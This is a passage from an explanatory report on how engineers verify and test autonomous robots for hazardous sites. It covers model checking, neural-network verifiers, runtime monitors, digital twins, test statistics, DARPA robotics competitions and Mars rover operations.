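Engineers first write the robot's decision rules as states and transitions. A state is one combination of the facts that matter, and a transition is a change that the rules or the surroundings allow. The engineers then specify a property that must always hold. The model checker follows every transition from the starting state, and if it reaches a state that breaks the property, it reports the path that led there.

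Suppose the corridor has three stretches. The model records whether the robot is at the entrance or in one of the stretches, whether the link is up, and whether the dose rate in each stretch is above the limit. This gives 4 × 2 × 2³ = 64 states. Two rules move the robot:

1. If the link is up and the next stretch is below the dose limit, the robot may walk forward.
2. If the link is down, the robot walks back one stretch.

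The link can drop or return at any time, and the dose rate in any stretch can rise. The search checks whether the robot can ever enter a stretch where the dose rate is above the limit, and it finds a violation after five transitions. The robot walks into the first stretch and then the second, the dose rate in the first stretch rises, the link drops, and the robot walks back into the first stretch. Each rule seems reasonable alone, and a rehearsal with a steady dose rate would not have exposed the fault.

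One fix is to let the robot walk back only into a stretch below the limit. The property then holds in every state the robot can reach, but a robot that never regains its link is no longer guaranteed to get back to the entrance eventually. If the first stretch is above the limit, a robot in the second stays there until its battery or electronics fail. The people who know the plant have to decide whether a short walk through a high dose rate is better than losing the robot.

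A corridor with 20 stretches would have about 44 million states. Model checkers can search models of that size, but each added yes-or-no fact doubles the number of states, so engineers leave out whatever they can, and the result depends on what they left out. This model treats the dose rate in the next stretch as known, whereas a real detector measures the dose rate at the robot's current position.

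Farrell, Luckcuck and colleagues (2026) note in *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems*, their report on a research workshop, that some model checkers can also handle probabilities. An engineer could then assume a 2% chance that the link drops in each stretch and calculate the probability that the robot gets out, though the result would be only as accurate as the 2% estimate.

### What a neural-network verifier proves

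Model checking suits rules that people have written down. A learned controller has no such rules, only a large number of trained values, so a neural-network verifier treats it as a mathematical function f. Engineers specify a region of inputs, usually a lower limit l and an upper limit u for each input, and a condition on the output. The verifier tries to prove that

f(x) meets the condition for every x with l ≤ x ≤ u,

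or to find an input that breaks it.

A very small network might set the walking speed v from the distance d to the nearest obstacle:

v = 0.5 · max(0, d − 1) − 0.5 · max(0, d − 2).

The speed v is zero until d reaches 1 metre, rises to 0.5 metres a second at 2 metres, and stays there. Suppose engineers want to prove that v never exceeds 0.6 when d is between 1 and 3 metres. The simplest method bounds each term separately. The first term is at most 1.0 and the second subtracts at least 0, so the method can only show that v is at most 1.0. The verifier therefore splits the range into smaller pieces and bounds the terms on each one, and with six pieces the proof succeeds. A better method tracks how both terms depend on d. Between 2 and 3 metres the changes in the two terms cancel and v is exactly 0.5, so two pieces are enough.

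The best current tools combine this kind of splitting with linear bounds and run on graphics cards, according to *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026). The main track had 3,373 problems, each with a time limit. The winning tool, α,β-CROWN, decided 3,164 (94%), proving 1,982 properties and finding counterexamples to 1,182.

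These results do not give a maximum network size, because difficulty also depends on the number of inputs and the width of the region. The networks ranged from a few hundred trained values to 138 million, in an image classifier. One set of problems used six image classifiers trained to be easier to verify. With 1,000 seconds per property, α,β-CROWN ran out of time on 5% of 60,000 properties, and on 14% of those for one classifier. Another of the six classified 41.2% of its test images correctly, but the tool could prove for only 27.8% that the classification would stay correct if every pixel changed by up to 1/255 of the brightness range. Many vision-language-action models have billions of trained values, far more than any network in the competition.

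Verification is more promising for small networks with few inputs. The competition included learned safety certificates, which resemble the barrier functions described earlier. The verifier has to show that a system satisfying the certificate stays safe from every state in a bounded region. The networks had 1,000 to 4,000 trained values, and the systems had two to six state variables. One study used 36 state variables for the Go2 robot.

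A proof about a network's individual outputs also reveals little about where a series of them will take the robot. Every commanded speed could be within limits while the robot walks towards a hole. Entrants in a related competition therefore check the network together with the system it controls (Sasaki, 2026).

Verifiers can have bugs too. One early-stage tool in the 2026 competition gave 955 answers that were wrong or lacked a valid counterexample, partly because of a late programming error, while the winner gave one such answer. In the longer term, the organisers want to require tools to output their proofs so that another program can check them.

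### Why no region contains every safe floor

The corridor robot's most important use of a network is to classify whether the floor ahead is safe. Engineers want to prove that the network correctly classifies every camera image of a safe floor, but they cannot define that set of images by lower and upper limits on each pixel.

The smallest region containing a photograph of a pale, dry floor and one of a dark, dry floor lets each pixel vary independently between its values in the two photographs. The region therefore includes an image of a pale floor with a dark patch shaped like a hole. A network must accept this image to pass the proof, so it would send the robot into a hole that looked like that.

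Narrow regions avoid this problem but cover very little. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, describe problems that alter anywhere from one to all 150,528 pixel values of a single photograph. Such changes can represent sensor noise or slightly different lighting, but not a puddle or a new viewpoint.

Another set of problems, from indoor robotics, does allow the camera to move, but only by about a hundredth of a millimetre either way. The limits on each pixel cover every value it takes during that movement. A walking robot's camera can move by centimetres at each step. Covering 2 centimetres in one direction would take about 1,000 regions, each about 0.02 millimetres wide, and sideways movement and rotation would multiply that number. The method also calculates its images from a dense three-dimensional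 scan of the room, and nobody has such a scan of the corridor.

A different approach replaces the camera with a second network that generates images. Kaulen and colleagues describe its use for a controller that steers an aircraft along a taxiway. The generator takes four numbers: the aircraft's distance from the centre line, its heading error and two values for changes in the surroundings. The verifier can then search over four numbers instead of thousands of pixels. However, the proof covers only the images that the generator can produce, and training a generator for the corridor would require pictures of it.

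Even a perfect description of the images would not cover hazards that a camera cannot see, such as the corroded grating mentioned earlier.

### Checks that run alongside the robot

Runtime verification checks a robot's behaviour during the mission instead of predicting it. A program called a monitor compares the stream of commands and sensor readings with a formal property, such as "the arm never applies torque before the operator has confirmed the valve". The monitor can detect a violation without a model of the corridor.

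*Safe-ROS* (Benjumea, Farrell and Dennis, 2025) combines a runtime check with proofs made beforehand. ROS, the Robot Operating System, is a widely used framework that passes messages between a robot's programs, many of which nobody has formally verified. Safe-ROS leaves navigation to these programs and adds a separate safety system made of small functions that engineers can verify. The prototype has one such function with one rule, which is to request a stop if the laser scanner detects an obstacle within 5 centimetres. A program between the navigation software and the motors normally passes speed commands through unchanged, but replaces them with zero when it receives that request.

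The researchers used a model checker to search every possible execution of the safety function for violations of

G (too close → F stopped),

where G means "always" and F means "eventually". They used a second tool to prove that the program in front of the motors outputs zero speed whenever there is a stop request. This second proof applies to a rewritten version of the program's logic, not to the Python code on the robot.

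They then tested the system on a four-wheeled robot that had to visit three inspection points and return. In a simulated nuclear waste store, the safety function stopped the robot so often that they adjusted the navigation software. It still intervened several times, so the navigation software did need a check. In a university laboratory, they moved cones and barrels away from their mapped positions, sometimes while the robot was driving, and the robot stopped every time. They do not report how many trials they ran, so the result does not establish an upper limit on the failure rate.

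Because the property requires only that the robot eventually stops, a robot that hits a barrel and then stops satisfies it. With the delay and braking assumed earlier for a dry floor, the corridor robot could stop within 5 centimetres only if it was moving slower than about 0.14 metres a second. Benjumea and colleagues acknowledge that their model checker cannot express deadlines and that the proof leaves out perception errors, message delays and imperfect motors. The proof covers only what the safety function has recorded about the obstacle and the stop.

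A runtime monitor can report a violation of a requirement with a deadline, such as "stopped within half a second", as soon as the deadline passes, but it can never report a violation of "eventually stopped", because the robot might still stop later.

Safe-ROS is meant to keep the safety system independent of the navigation software, ideally with its own computer and sensors. In the prototype, the two shared a computer and sensors, so a faulty laser scanner could have disabled both. Benjumea and colleagues point out that a simple hardware cut-off could enforce the current rule. They plan to add functions that a cut-off cannot provide, such as guiding the robot back to a door. The corridor robot needs such functions because stopping is not always safe.

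Monitors can also check whether the assumptions behind earlier proofs still hold. Farrell and colleagues warn that operating outside those assumptions can invalidate the results. In the corridor, a monitor could measure the deceleration at each short test stop and lower the speed limit if the floor is more slippery than the safety filter assumes.

### Simulators and digital twins

A digital twin is a simulation of a particular place or machine that exchanges data with it. *iFAN Ecosystem* (Do, Meece and colleagues, 2026) describes one for testing robots in nuclear plants. It links a three-dimensional model of a plant to a physics simulator of a pressurised-water reactor, and changes in one appear in the other. Users can simulate radiation, drive a robot through a virtual-reality headset and rehearse a task without risking real equipment. The live data come from the reactor simulator, not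 from a working plant.

Such a twin is good at catching errors in how the parts of a system fit together. The team might find that the arm cannot reach the valve from the only firm place to stand, that two programs use different units, or that the return journey needs more battery than planned. The team could also simulate the mission hundreds of times, dropping the link at a different moment each time.

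The twin is much weaker at catching errors that come from the simulation itself. Do and colleagues offer the same environment for training a controller and for validating it afterwards. This saves effort, but a mistake in the environment can affect both. Suppose the simulated floor has twice the grip of the real one. The controller learns to brake late, so the robot stops in time during validation but slides on the real floor. Running more simulations makes the measured success rate more precise, but no better as an estimate of how often the robot will stop in time on the real floor.

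Appearance can cause the same problem. Do and colleagues built their plant components from simple geometric shapes, with cylinders for some of the pumps. These shapes are adequate for planning a route, but a camera-based controller trained and validated only on clean cylinders has not been tested on dented pipes, hanging cables or insulation that has fallen across the floor.

Testing in a second simulator, built by other people with a different physics engine, would reveal some of these errors, as would varying the grip, lighting and delay well beyond their training values. Physical tests remain necessary because both simulators could share an assumption, such as a rigid floor. Farrell and colleagues describe a robot arm for capturing space debris, for which researchers wrote 20 formal requirements. Runtime monitors detected faults that the researchers had deliberately introduced, and hardware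 tests exposed problems with requirements that had appeared satisfied in simulation.

A twin also describes a plant as its builders last knew it. After an accident, the team could use it to simulate many versions of the damage, with different blockages, holes and dose rates, and look for those in which the mission fails. This may reveal weaknesses in the plan, but the robot's success rate across the simulated versions is not its probability of success in the corridor, because nobody knows how likely each version is.

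### Counting runs without a failure

The most direct evidence is a count of physical test runs. Suppose each run fails independently with probability p. The chance of n runs without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of p at which this chance has fallen to 5%:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

This approximation is called the rule of three. After 300 runs without a failure, the bound is about 1%. If the true rate is that high, the chance of at least one failure in the next m runs is

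1 − (1 − p)ᵐ = 1 − 0.05^(m/n).

For 50 runs in service, this comes to 39%.

| Test runs, no failures | Upper bound on failure rate | Upper bound on chance of a failure in 50 service runs |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% | 99% |
| 100 | 3.0% | 78% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 39% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 14% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 5% |

A robot that passes 300 runs may be far more reliable than 99%, but the test cannot show this. A single failure in the 300 runs would raise the bound on the failure rate to about 1.6%. If engineers then retrain the controller to fix the fault, strictly speaking they have a new controller and must restart the count from zero.

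The calculation also assumes that the test runs and the service runs are independent draws from the same conditions. This may be nearly true of a routine inspection, where the robot walks the same mapped route each week. But 300 runs in one mock-up of the corridor don't meet the assumption, because they all share the same floor, lighting and valve. They mostly measure how reliably the robot repeats a task in one place.

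Spreading the runs over several mock-ups helps, but less than the total number of runs suggests. Suppose the team makes 30 runs in each of ten mock-ups and none fails. If the robot always fails in some places and never fails in others, the 300 runs have tested only ten places. The upper bound on the proportion of places where it fails is then 26%, rather than the 1% that 300 independent runs would give. Even the 26% figure assumes that the mock-ups are a random sample of places like the corridor, when in practice the team builds the kinds of damage it can imagine.

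In the first section's calculation, a 1% bound on the failure rate in tests becomes a 51% bound in service if the total variation distance between test and service conditions is 0.5. Nobody can measure that distance beforehand for an unmapped site, so a count of successful runs gives no numerical limit on the failure rate there. Test results can still justify rejecting a robot that fails often in the mock-ups.

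### A different method for each component

Since no single method covers the whole robot, Farrell and colleagues, whose workshop included the computer scientist Michael Fisher, argue for using different methods on different components. Each component gets a statement of what it assumes and what it guarantees if the assumption holds. Engineers verify the guarantee with whichever method suits that component, then check that every assumption matches a guarantee made elsewhere. The workshop report illustrates this with a planetary rover divided into four components. The corridor robot might be divided as follows:

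| Component | Suitable method | What it still assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Decision rules | Model checking | Correct reports of link state and dose rate |
| Safety filter | Mathematical proof | Known braking and sensor range |
| Small learned controller with few inputs | Neural-network verification | Readings within the verified region |
| Camera-based hole detection | Simulation and test counts | Test scenes that resemble the corridor |
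| Whole robot | Rehearsals with runtime monitors | Rehearsals that resemble the mission |

Engineers can also use the results of one method to correct another. Farrell and colleagues describe a project in which a robot handed table legs to a person during assembly. The researchers combined formal verification, simulation and physical experiments, and used the results of each to improve the models or requirements in the others. For the corridor, engineers who saw a slip during a rehearsal could change the braking value in the filter's proof and then repeat the simulations.

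Farrell and colleagues leave open how to combine such different results into an overall level of confidence. A proof that the filter stops the robot before every reported hole cannot easily be combined with a test in which the camera detected 299 holes out of 300. Two methods may also verify slightly different properties under the same name. For example, "stopped" may mean that a message has been stored in one check and that the robot's feet are still in another.

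A more serious objection is that the proved parts may not be the ones that fail. Engineers can prove properties of decision rules because those rules are small, precise and separate from the physical world. But failures may come mainly from the camera, the floor and the contact between gripper and valve, which are the hardest parts to describe formally. If those parts cause nine failures in ten, proving the decision rules correct prevents at most one in ten.

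The proofs are still worth having, since the fault in the corridor's two walking rules could have led to the loss of the robot, and a small model was enough to find it. Verified rules can also limit the damage when an unverified component fails, provided they receive correct information about it. But once the rules have passed, another proof about them would not test the assumptions in the right-hand column of the table. Any time left before entry is probably better spent testing the robot on wet steel, with dust on its lenses.

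## Field trials and competitions on unknown ground

A mock-up contains only the hazards its builders thought of. A competition is a harder test, because outsiders design the course and can change it between runs. The US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) has held three competitions that resemble parts of the corridor job: the Robotics Challenge (ended in 2015), the Subterranean Challenge (ended in 2021) and the Triage Challenge (ended in November 2026).

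### The Robotics Challenge

In the final of the Robotics Challenge, each robot had an hour to drive a car, climb out of it, open a door, turn a valve, use a drill, do a surprise task, cross rubble or debris, and climb stairs. TRACLabs, whose team came ninth, reports that 23 teams entered. A team from KAIST, a South Korean university, won. The first three teams completed every task, so their times decided their ranking.

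DARPA restricted communications on part of the course, where operators could rely only on a channel of 9,600 bits a second. At that rate, a 50-kilobyte picture takes about 42 seconds to send, which makes steering by camera impractical. As Atkeson, Babu and colleagues explain in *What Happened at the DARPA Robotics Challenge, and Why?*, operators typically marked an object such as a valve in a picture or laser scan, and software then worked out the movements. The robots kept their own balance. None could act on an instruction as general as "turn valve 204", because programmers had written a separate plan for each task.

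Many of the robots needed people to rescue them. No two-legged robot that fell got up again. IEEE Spectrum's *DARPA Robotics Challenge* shows one robot leaking hydraulic fluid after it fell while getting out of the car, and another team carrying its robot away on a stretcher. Some robots with wheels or tracks fell too. Atkeson and colleagues conclude that only two of the teams that attempted every task would have survived both days of missions without help. These were Carnegie Mellon's team, with the tracked robot CHIMP, and WPI-CMU, a joint team with Worcester Polytechnic Institute that used a humanoid. WPI-CMU was their own team, and they relied on video and on voluntary reports from the other teams, so their conclusion deserves some caution.

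They found no robot that fell because it moved too fast, but hurrying did make the operators perform worse. Each of the top six teams made at least one major operator error that led to a fall, a reset, a long delay or a failed task, even though successful operators had practised for months. Small differences from the practice setup also caused trouble. KAIST had problems with a drill bit slightly longer than the one it had practised with, and another team's robot had a 4-centimetre error in its estimate of the ground height and fell as it left the rubble. Three teams had software faults that had not shown up in simulation or in practice on physical replicas of the tasks.

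Atkeson and colleagues doubt that more simulation or formal verification would have helped much, because the assumptions behind a proof leave out too much of what goes wrong, such as a slipping foot or friction that changes with leaking oil. This is a fair account of the falls, but a model checker that allowed the communications link to drop at any time could have found the gaps behind two other failures they describe. CHIMP lost its link while driving and crashed the car, though it could easily have stopped by itself. WPI-CMU had programmed no response to a lost link, and lost its link for at least six minutes in front of the stairs, where DARPA had scheduled full communications.

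### Stopping before a fall

The WPI-CMU robot did not fall on either day. Its controller looked for signs of an impending failure, stopped the current movement and let a remote supervisor intervene, as Atkeson, Babu and colleagues describe in *NO FALLS, NO RESETS*. The warning came from the capture point, which is roughly where the robot would have to place its foot to come to rest. In a standard simplified model of balance, with a correction for outside forces, the capture point is

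c = x + v√(z/g) + Fz/(mg),

where x is the horizontal position of the robot's centre of mass, v its speed, z its height, m the robot's mass, g the acceleration due to gravity and F the push from outside.

Suppose a 150-kilogram robot has its centre of mass 1 metre above the ground. It leans forward at 0.2 metres a second while a jammed drill pulls it forward with a force of 100 newtons. The second and third terms are then 6.4 and 6.8 centimetres, so the capture point is about 13 centimetres ahead of the centre of mass. If the toes are 12 centimetres ahead of the centre of mass, the robot will tip unless something changes, even though its centre of mass is still above its feet.

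The team compared several warning signals using a near-fall during the drill task. The position of the centre of mass usually warned too late because it does not include speed. The uncorrected capture point did not account for the outside force, and the centre of pressure under the feet gave too many false alarms.

In a rehearsal, the robot caught on a door frame while stepping sideways. Its controller detected the unexpected force and delayed lifting the foot. Stopping worked because both feet were still on the ground. A robot that had already lifted the foot would have needed a different response.

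### One supervisor underground

The Subterranean Challenge allowed only one person to manage each team of robots. Its final took place in a cavern in Kentucky in September 2021. The course combined tunnels, multi-storey urban structures and caves, with darkness, smoke machines and obstacles that moved when a robot came near. *Team CERBERUS Wins the DARPA Subterranean Challenge* (Tranzatto, Dharmadhikari and colleagues, 2022) describes the rules and the winning team's run.

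Each team had 30 minutes to prepare and 60 minutes to find 40 targets, including mannequins, mobile phones and rooms filled with gas. A report earned a point if it named the right type of target and placed it within 5 metres of its true position. Teams could submit only 45 reports, which discouraged guessing. DARPA rearranged the course before the scored run and forbade teams to use maps from their two practice runs.

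CERBERUS, an international group that included ETH Zurich, tied with CSIRO Data61, a team led by Australia's national science agency. Each scored 23 points, and the other six teams scored 18, 17, 13, 7, 2 and 2. The tie-break favoured the team that had scored its last point earlier. CERBERUS scored its last point with more than a minute left and CSIRO Data61 with less than 30 seconds left, so CERBERUS won the $2 million prize. That margin is far too small to show that one system was better.

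The CERBERUS supervisor assigned each of four ANYmal robots an area to explore and could draw a boundary around it. The robots chose their own routes and footsteps inside that area. The supervisor could also let a robot leave radio range for a set time, after which it had to return. In the scored run, these times ranged from 5 to 13 minutes. The return could take as long again, so a trip might last 10 to 26 minutes. As a last resort, the supervisor could send a robot to a single point on the map. He teleoperated only one machine, a roving robot on a cable, which he parked at the main junction to extend the radio network.

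A learned controller moved each robot's legs, while other software bounded the robot's autonomy by enforcing limits on place and time. Tranzatto and colleagues believe that short, frequent trips worked better than long ones because the supervisor could redirect the robots, but they had no comparable run with long trips to test this.

CSIRO Data61 used tracked robots, Spot robots and drones, which *Heterogeneous Ground and Air Platforms, Homogeneous Sensing* (2021) describes as sharing the same kind of sensing. According to *Human-Robot Team Performance Compared to Full Robot Autonomy* (2022), the operator could choose between teleoperation, single waypoints, directed autonomy and full autonomy. When exploring, the robots headed for the edge of the map expected to yield the most new information. In both teams, the robots detected objects and the supervisor decided which detections to submit.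 That division suits a task in which each false report uses up part of a small allowance, as a wrong valve would in the corridor.

### Too many reports for one person

CERBERUS scored nothing between the 15th and 33rd minutes. In the five minutes before that gap, one robot had sent 30 reports of carbon dioxide. The team had set the alarm threshold at 1,500 parts per million, half the official figure, to detect leaks from further away. The supervisor had to examine these reports while directing the robots. When he switched to another robot, he could wait several more seconds for its map to arrive over the shared link.

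He was also too busy to decide where the robots should leave their radio relays, small devices that extend the network, and the robots dropped three of the eight they carried. Tranzatto and colleagues also attribute this to the robots working reliably enough out of range that relays mattered less. They think an automatic rule would have led the robots to drop more. Another entrant, Team Explorer, had automatic rules based on distance, line of sight and signal strength. The corridor robot could probably be allowed to drop relays without approval, provided they do not block the way out.

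### How the robots got stuck

None of the four CERBERUS walking robots fell, but they spent about half their time on the course standing still or otherwise out of operation:

| Robot | First area | Time on course | Share of time in operation | Distance | Objects scored |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ANYmal 1 | Tunnel | 57 min | 31% | 240 m | 8 |
| ANYmal 2 | Cave | 60 min | 69% | 687 m | 8 |
| ANYmal 3 | Cave | 47 min | 34% | 311 m | 1 |
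| ANYmal 4 | Urban | 50 min | 58% | 500 m | 6 |

ANYmal 1 was walking to a new area when a moving obstacle blocked its path. After it had made no progress for some time, a monitoring program commanded a retreat along the robot's earlier path, but the obstacle blocked that route too. Only the supervisor could cancel the retreat, and that part of the course had no radio contact. The supervisor did not realise ANYmal 1 was still working, and the robot stayed there until the end of the run. ANYmal 4 met a similar obstacle within radio range, so the supervisor cancelled its retreat and sent it elsewhere.

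Two sensible rules and a lost link together trapped the robot, as in the model-checking example. The corridor robot should therefore give up on a blocked retreat after a set time and plan another route from its latest map.

Some delays came from conflicts between two programs, one that proposed routes for exploration and a more conservative one that checked whether the robot could walk them. When two construction cones left a gap too narrow for ANYmal 4, the checking program correctly rejected it. But it did not send the reason to the exploration program, which kept proposing the same gap. ANYmal 2 spent about 20 seconds caught on a scaffolding pole, partly because up to half a second passed between planning a path and starting to follow it. The pole was then so close that it disappeared from the robot's map, and new paths were planned through it.

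Caution also had drawbacks. In the first practice run, conservative settings stopped a robot from climbing a short flight of stairs until the supervisor intervened. At a longer staircase leading down, the laser scanner could not detect the bottom steps, so the exploration program found no route and the supervisor again had to give the command. A person who can see the stairs on camera can reasonably overrule the program, but only while the communication link works.

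Another robot in that practice run caught a foot in a railway track. As it tried to keep moving, its motors drew too much current and it shut down. In the scored run, the planning software favored routes around high rails. If a robot had to cross them, it first turned so that it could walk with the rail between its legs. A robot that pushes harder when its foot is caught needs a limit on motor current that makes it back away before it shuts down.

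The team lost the use of a drone for a simpler reason. Nobody had marked the space above the starting area as forbidden, so the drone explored upwards instead of entering the cave. A safety pilot landed it by hand, but no pilot would be available inside the reactor building.

### How the ANYmal robots learned to walk

The robots' walking controller came from work that Miki and colleagues (2022) describe in *Learning robust perceptive locomotion for quadrupedal robots in the wild*. They wanted a robot to use its view of the ground to place its feet, but to keep walking when that view was wrong. A camera or laser scanner may mistake tall grass for solid ground, or miss a step behind smoke. The method, known as teacher-student training, has four steps:

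1. In simulation, a program called the teacher learns by reinforcement learning to walk over randomly generated ground, including slopes, steps and stairs. It receives exact ground heights around each foot and facts that a real robot cannot measure directly, such as the friction under its feet.
2. A second program, the student, receives only what the real robot would have: readings from its joints and body, and ground heights with simulated errors. Some errors are small, some shift the heights under a foot, and some make the readings nearly useless.
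3. The student walks in simulation, and training adjusts it to produce the actions that the teacher would choose in the same situation.
4. Engineers transfer the finished student to the physical robot.

The teacher makes learning easier by splitting the problem in two. It learns good movements by trial and error without also having to work out which readings are false. The student can then learn to deal with false readings, because it always has a correct answer to copy. The student trains on its own walking, so it also gets examples of how to recover from its own mistakes, which simple behaviour cloning lacks.

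In simplified form, training minimises

‖u_student − u_teacher‖² + λ‖ĥ − h‖²,

where u is an action, h the true ground and other hidden facts, ĥ the student's estimate of them, and λ a constant that sets the importance of the estimate. The second term pushes the student to reconstruct the ground from a history of noisy readings.

The student also learns how much to rely on vision. Let e be the features it extracts from the ground heights, and m a summary of what it has sensed recently, including through its legs. It calculates

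b = m + w · e,

where each feature in e has its own weight in w, between 0 and 1. The student computes the weights from the same recent history. If the height readings show a solid surface but a foot sinks through it, as in deep snow, the weights can fall, and the robot then walks mainly by feel. *Recent Approaches for Perceptive Legged Locomotion* (2022) contrasts this with methods in which engineers combine learned and conventional components, since here training determines even the use of vision.

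Miki and colleagues' robot walked in a range of natural surroundings and completed an hour-long hike in the Alps in about the time recommended for people. At the Subterranean final, their controller took four robots over rails, slopes and rubble without a fall. In 2019, only two of the competition's 11 teams used legged robots as their main ground vehicles, and neither did well, but the top six teams in the final all used four-legged robots.

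This is good evidence that a learned walking controller can cope with unfamiliar ground, but planning software steered the robots away from ground it classified as unsafe, and the team limited them to 0.7 metres a second although they could exceed 1. The results cannot be compared directly with the falls of 2015, because four-legged robots are more stable than humanoids and these robots did not have to turn valves.

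Walking by feel also handles some failures of vision much better than others. A foot eventually reaches something solid when snow hides firm ground, but not when dust hides the hole in the corridor floor. Tranzatto and colleagues added a safety margin around drops after field tests because their robots often mapped such places poorly. In the corridor, it would be sensible to use the vision weights as a further warning, slowing the robot when they fall and stopping it if they stay low. This would first require testing whether the weights reliably fall when the view is bad, because training did not reward their use as a warning.

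### More agile robots in 2026

More recent controllers are much more agile. *Agile perceptive multi-skill locomotion for quadrupedal robots in the wild* (2026) describes one that takes a four-legged robot over stairs, hurdles, stepping stones, gaps and fallen branches using only onboard sensors and computing. The robot briefly reached 6 metres a second while dropping down from obstacles. A single program contains all the skills and switches between them on its own.

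That arrangement makes it harder to allow walking while blocking jumping. If the two were separate programs, ordinary code could do this, as the staged plan for the corridor assumes. With a single program, engineers have to restrict its outputs or surroundings instead, for instance by refusing any route that contains a gap. The filter that Sankaranarayanan and colleagues tested underground in 2026 worked from outside the program, correcting unsafe speed commands whatever their source.

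Emergency services are also trying out four-legged robots, though under closer human control. ExecutiveGov's *DHS Evaluates MANET Systems and Unmanned Ground Vehicles* reports that US first responders used a robot built on Spot to deliver medical supplies inside a multi-storey building and carry sensors into potentially hazardous places while operators watched live video remotely. Responders also checked whether the robot would fit in their vehicles and a helicopter, which can determine whether it reaches the site at all. The exercise did not test how a learned controller behaves when the communications link fails.

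### The Triage Challenge

The Triage Challenge tested robots that help medics after a disaster with many casualties. Drones and ground robots had to find injured people, assess them and report to the medics who would follow. *When a Catastrophe Is Too Big or Dangerous* (Tucker, 2026) describes a rehearsal by the University of Maryland's team, RoboScout, at a staged 13-vehicle crash. Two drones and three four-legged robots had ten minutes to locate and photograph victims before the medics went in with a map on their tablets.

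The final took place at a disaster training site in Texas in November 2026, with actors and manikins as casualties. DARPA's *Demonstrating the Full Potential of Rapid, Life-saving Triage* sets out two parts. In the first, robots had to find casualties, make a rapid assessment, identify injuries and, optionally, measure vital signs. Teams whose robots passed these tests with full autonomy could enter the second part, in which they worked with medics. Its score combined five measures:

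| Measure | Weight |
|---|---|
| Machines locate casualties quickly and accurately | 25% |
| Machines make a quick and accurate first assessment | 25% |
| Medics treat severely injured casualties in time | 20% |
| Team gives casualties the right evacuation priority | 15% |
| Team identifies casualties for the first evacuation vehicles | 15% |

According to DARPA's list of winners, RoboScout took the $1.5 million grand prize for this second part, and DART, a team from the research organisation Battelle, came second. DART had won three of the four separate tests of sensing components, and RoboScout only the one for vital signs. The medics also needed to receive the information in a usable form. RoboScout's tablet display may have helped, although the published results do not isolate its effect.

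An earlier event shows how much a ranking can depend on the scenario. In 2025, teams faced an attack on an aircraft and an ambush at night. By DARPA's scores, DART came first in one run with 536 points and fourth in the other with 192. Coordinated Robotics came fourth in the run DART won, with 267 points, and first in the other, with 279. A buyer who had seen only one of these runs could have chosen the wrong system for the other.

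The rules of the final added 15 points if the robots worked autonomously for at least 60% of a scenario. This bonus encouraged teams to develop autonomy, but it also rewarded them for leaving a robot in autonomous mode when a person might have done better. The Subterranean Challenge created a more natural incentive for autonomy by making radio contact unreliable.

In *UMD's Team RoboScout Wins $1.5M DARPA Triage*, Herschbach (2026) quotes DARPA's director as claiming that the event had "decisively proven" the superiority of human-machine teams. The published scoring compares these teams only with one another, not with medics working alone, so it cannot measure how much the robots improved the medics' work. Medics could also walk up to a stranded robot, which makes the event a weaker test for places that people cannot enter.

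### From one run to a real mission

Competitions expose faults that component tests miss, because they test the whole system at once. The retreat that trapped ANYmal 1 involved its planner, its recovery rules, the radio network and the supervisor's display, each of which might have passed its own test. Competitions also allow a better comparison between teams than demonstrations that each team designs for itself, because all the teams face the same tasks and scoring.

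Field trials and competitions provide much less evidence about rare failures. In the scored run of the final, the four CERBERUS robots walked a total of 1,738 metres without falling. If falls happen independently and equally often on all ground, the 95% upper bound on the fall rate is about 1.7 per kilometre. At that rate, a robot would have a 16% chance of falling during a 100-metre walk in and out of the corridor. The true rate was probably lower, because the team had used its robots extensively elsewhere, but the scored run alone cannot establish that.

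Team CERBERUS also prepared extensively, so an emergency team that bought the same robots should not expect the same performance without a similar routine. CERBERUS spent 86 days on field deployments at 15 sites in four countries. It ran a smaller test every week, and before each deployment it froze the software once every robot had passed a trial mission. The afternoon before the scored run, it decided against changes that might have improved planning and mapping.

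Scoring rules also reward different choices than a real mission would. ANYmal 1 and ANYmal 2 each earned eight points, although ANYmal 1 ended the run trapped and ANYmal 2 kept working. The competition treated their contributions as equal, but on a real mission the loss of ANYmal 1 would count. In the second practice run, CERBERUS was more careful and kept every robot within radio range so that all of them would be available for the scored run. The robots explored less new ground, and the team scored six points, down from seven the day before.

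An hour-long run is also too short to show much about wear. WPI-CMU's humanoid typically went only hours or, at most, days between hardware failures, and the team often ran it with some component not working. Using the drill with two hands had been more reliable when both electric forearms worked, but they rarely worked at the same time, so planning to use it that way turned out to be a serious mistake. At the Subterranean final, team members cleaned sensor glass and checked plugs the evening before a run. Nobody could do that between days of work in a contaminated building.

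## Operating records from Mars

Mars rovers have worked without hands-on maintenance since Sojourner landed in 1997. They provide the longest record of supervisory control in a place where nobody can rescue the machine. This record is good evidence about limits, staged work and fault handling, but the software that steers the rovers is not a learned controller.

### A day's work

A radio signal takes about 4 to 24 minutes to reach Mars (Buntz, 2026, *NASA tests AI route planning for Perseverance rover drives on Mars*), so nobody can steer a rover there directly. *NASA’s Perseverance Rover Completes First AI-Planned Drive on Mars* (JPL, 2026) describes how drives are usually planned instead. People at JPL, the NASA laboratory in California that runs the rover, study images and status data and sketch a route. They mark it with waypoints, usually no more than 100 metres apart, where the rover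 takes up new instructions. Engineers simulate the commands before sending them. An orbiter relays the plan to the rover, and the team sees the result only afterwards.

During the drive, software stops the rover if a reading such as tilt, wheel slip or motor current exceeds a set limit. For example, the rover stops if a steering motor draws more than 2.5 amps for more than two seconds. The team then looks for the cause and plans the next day's work. In the terms used earlier, each day is a step in a staged task, with a hold point each night.

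Not all of these stops are failures. *Robotic Operations During Perseverance's First Extended Mission*, by Verma, Maimone and colleagues, uses "fault" for any unscheduled interruption of a movement command. Every self-steered drive should end with one, because the rover keeps driving until its time runs out. A "no path" fault usually means the rover has met an unexpected obstacle and not driven over it.

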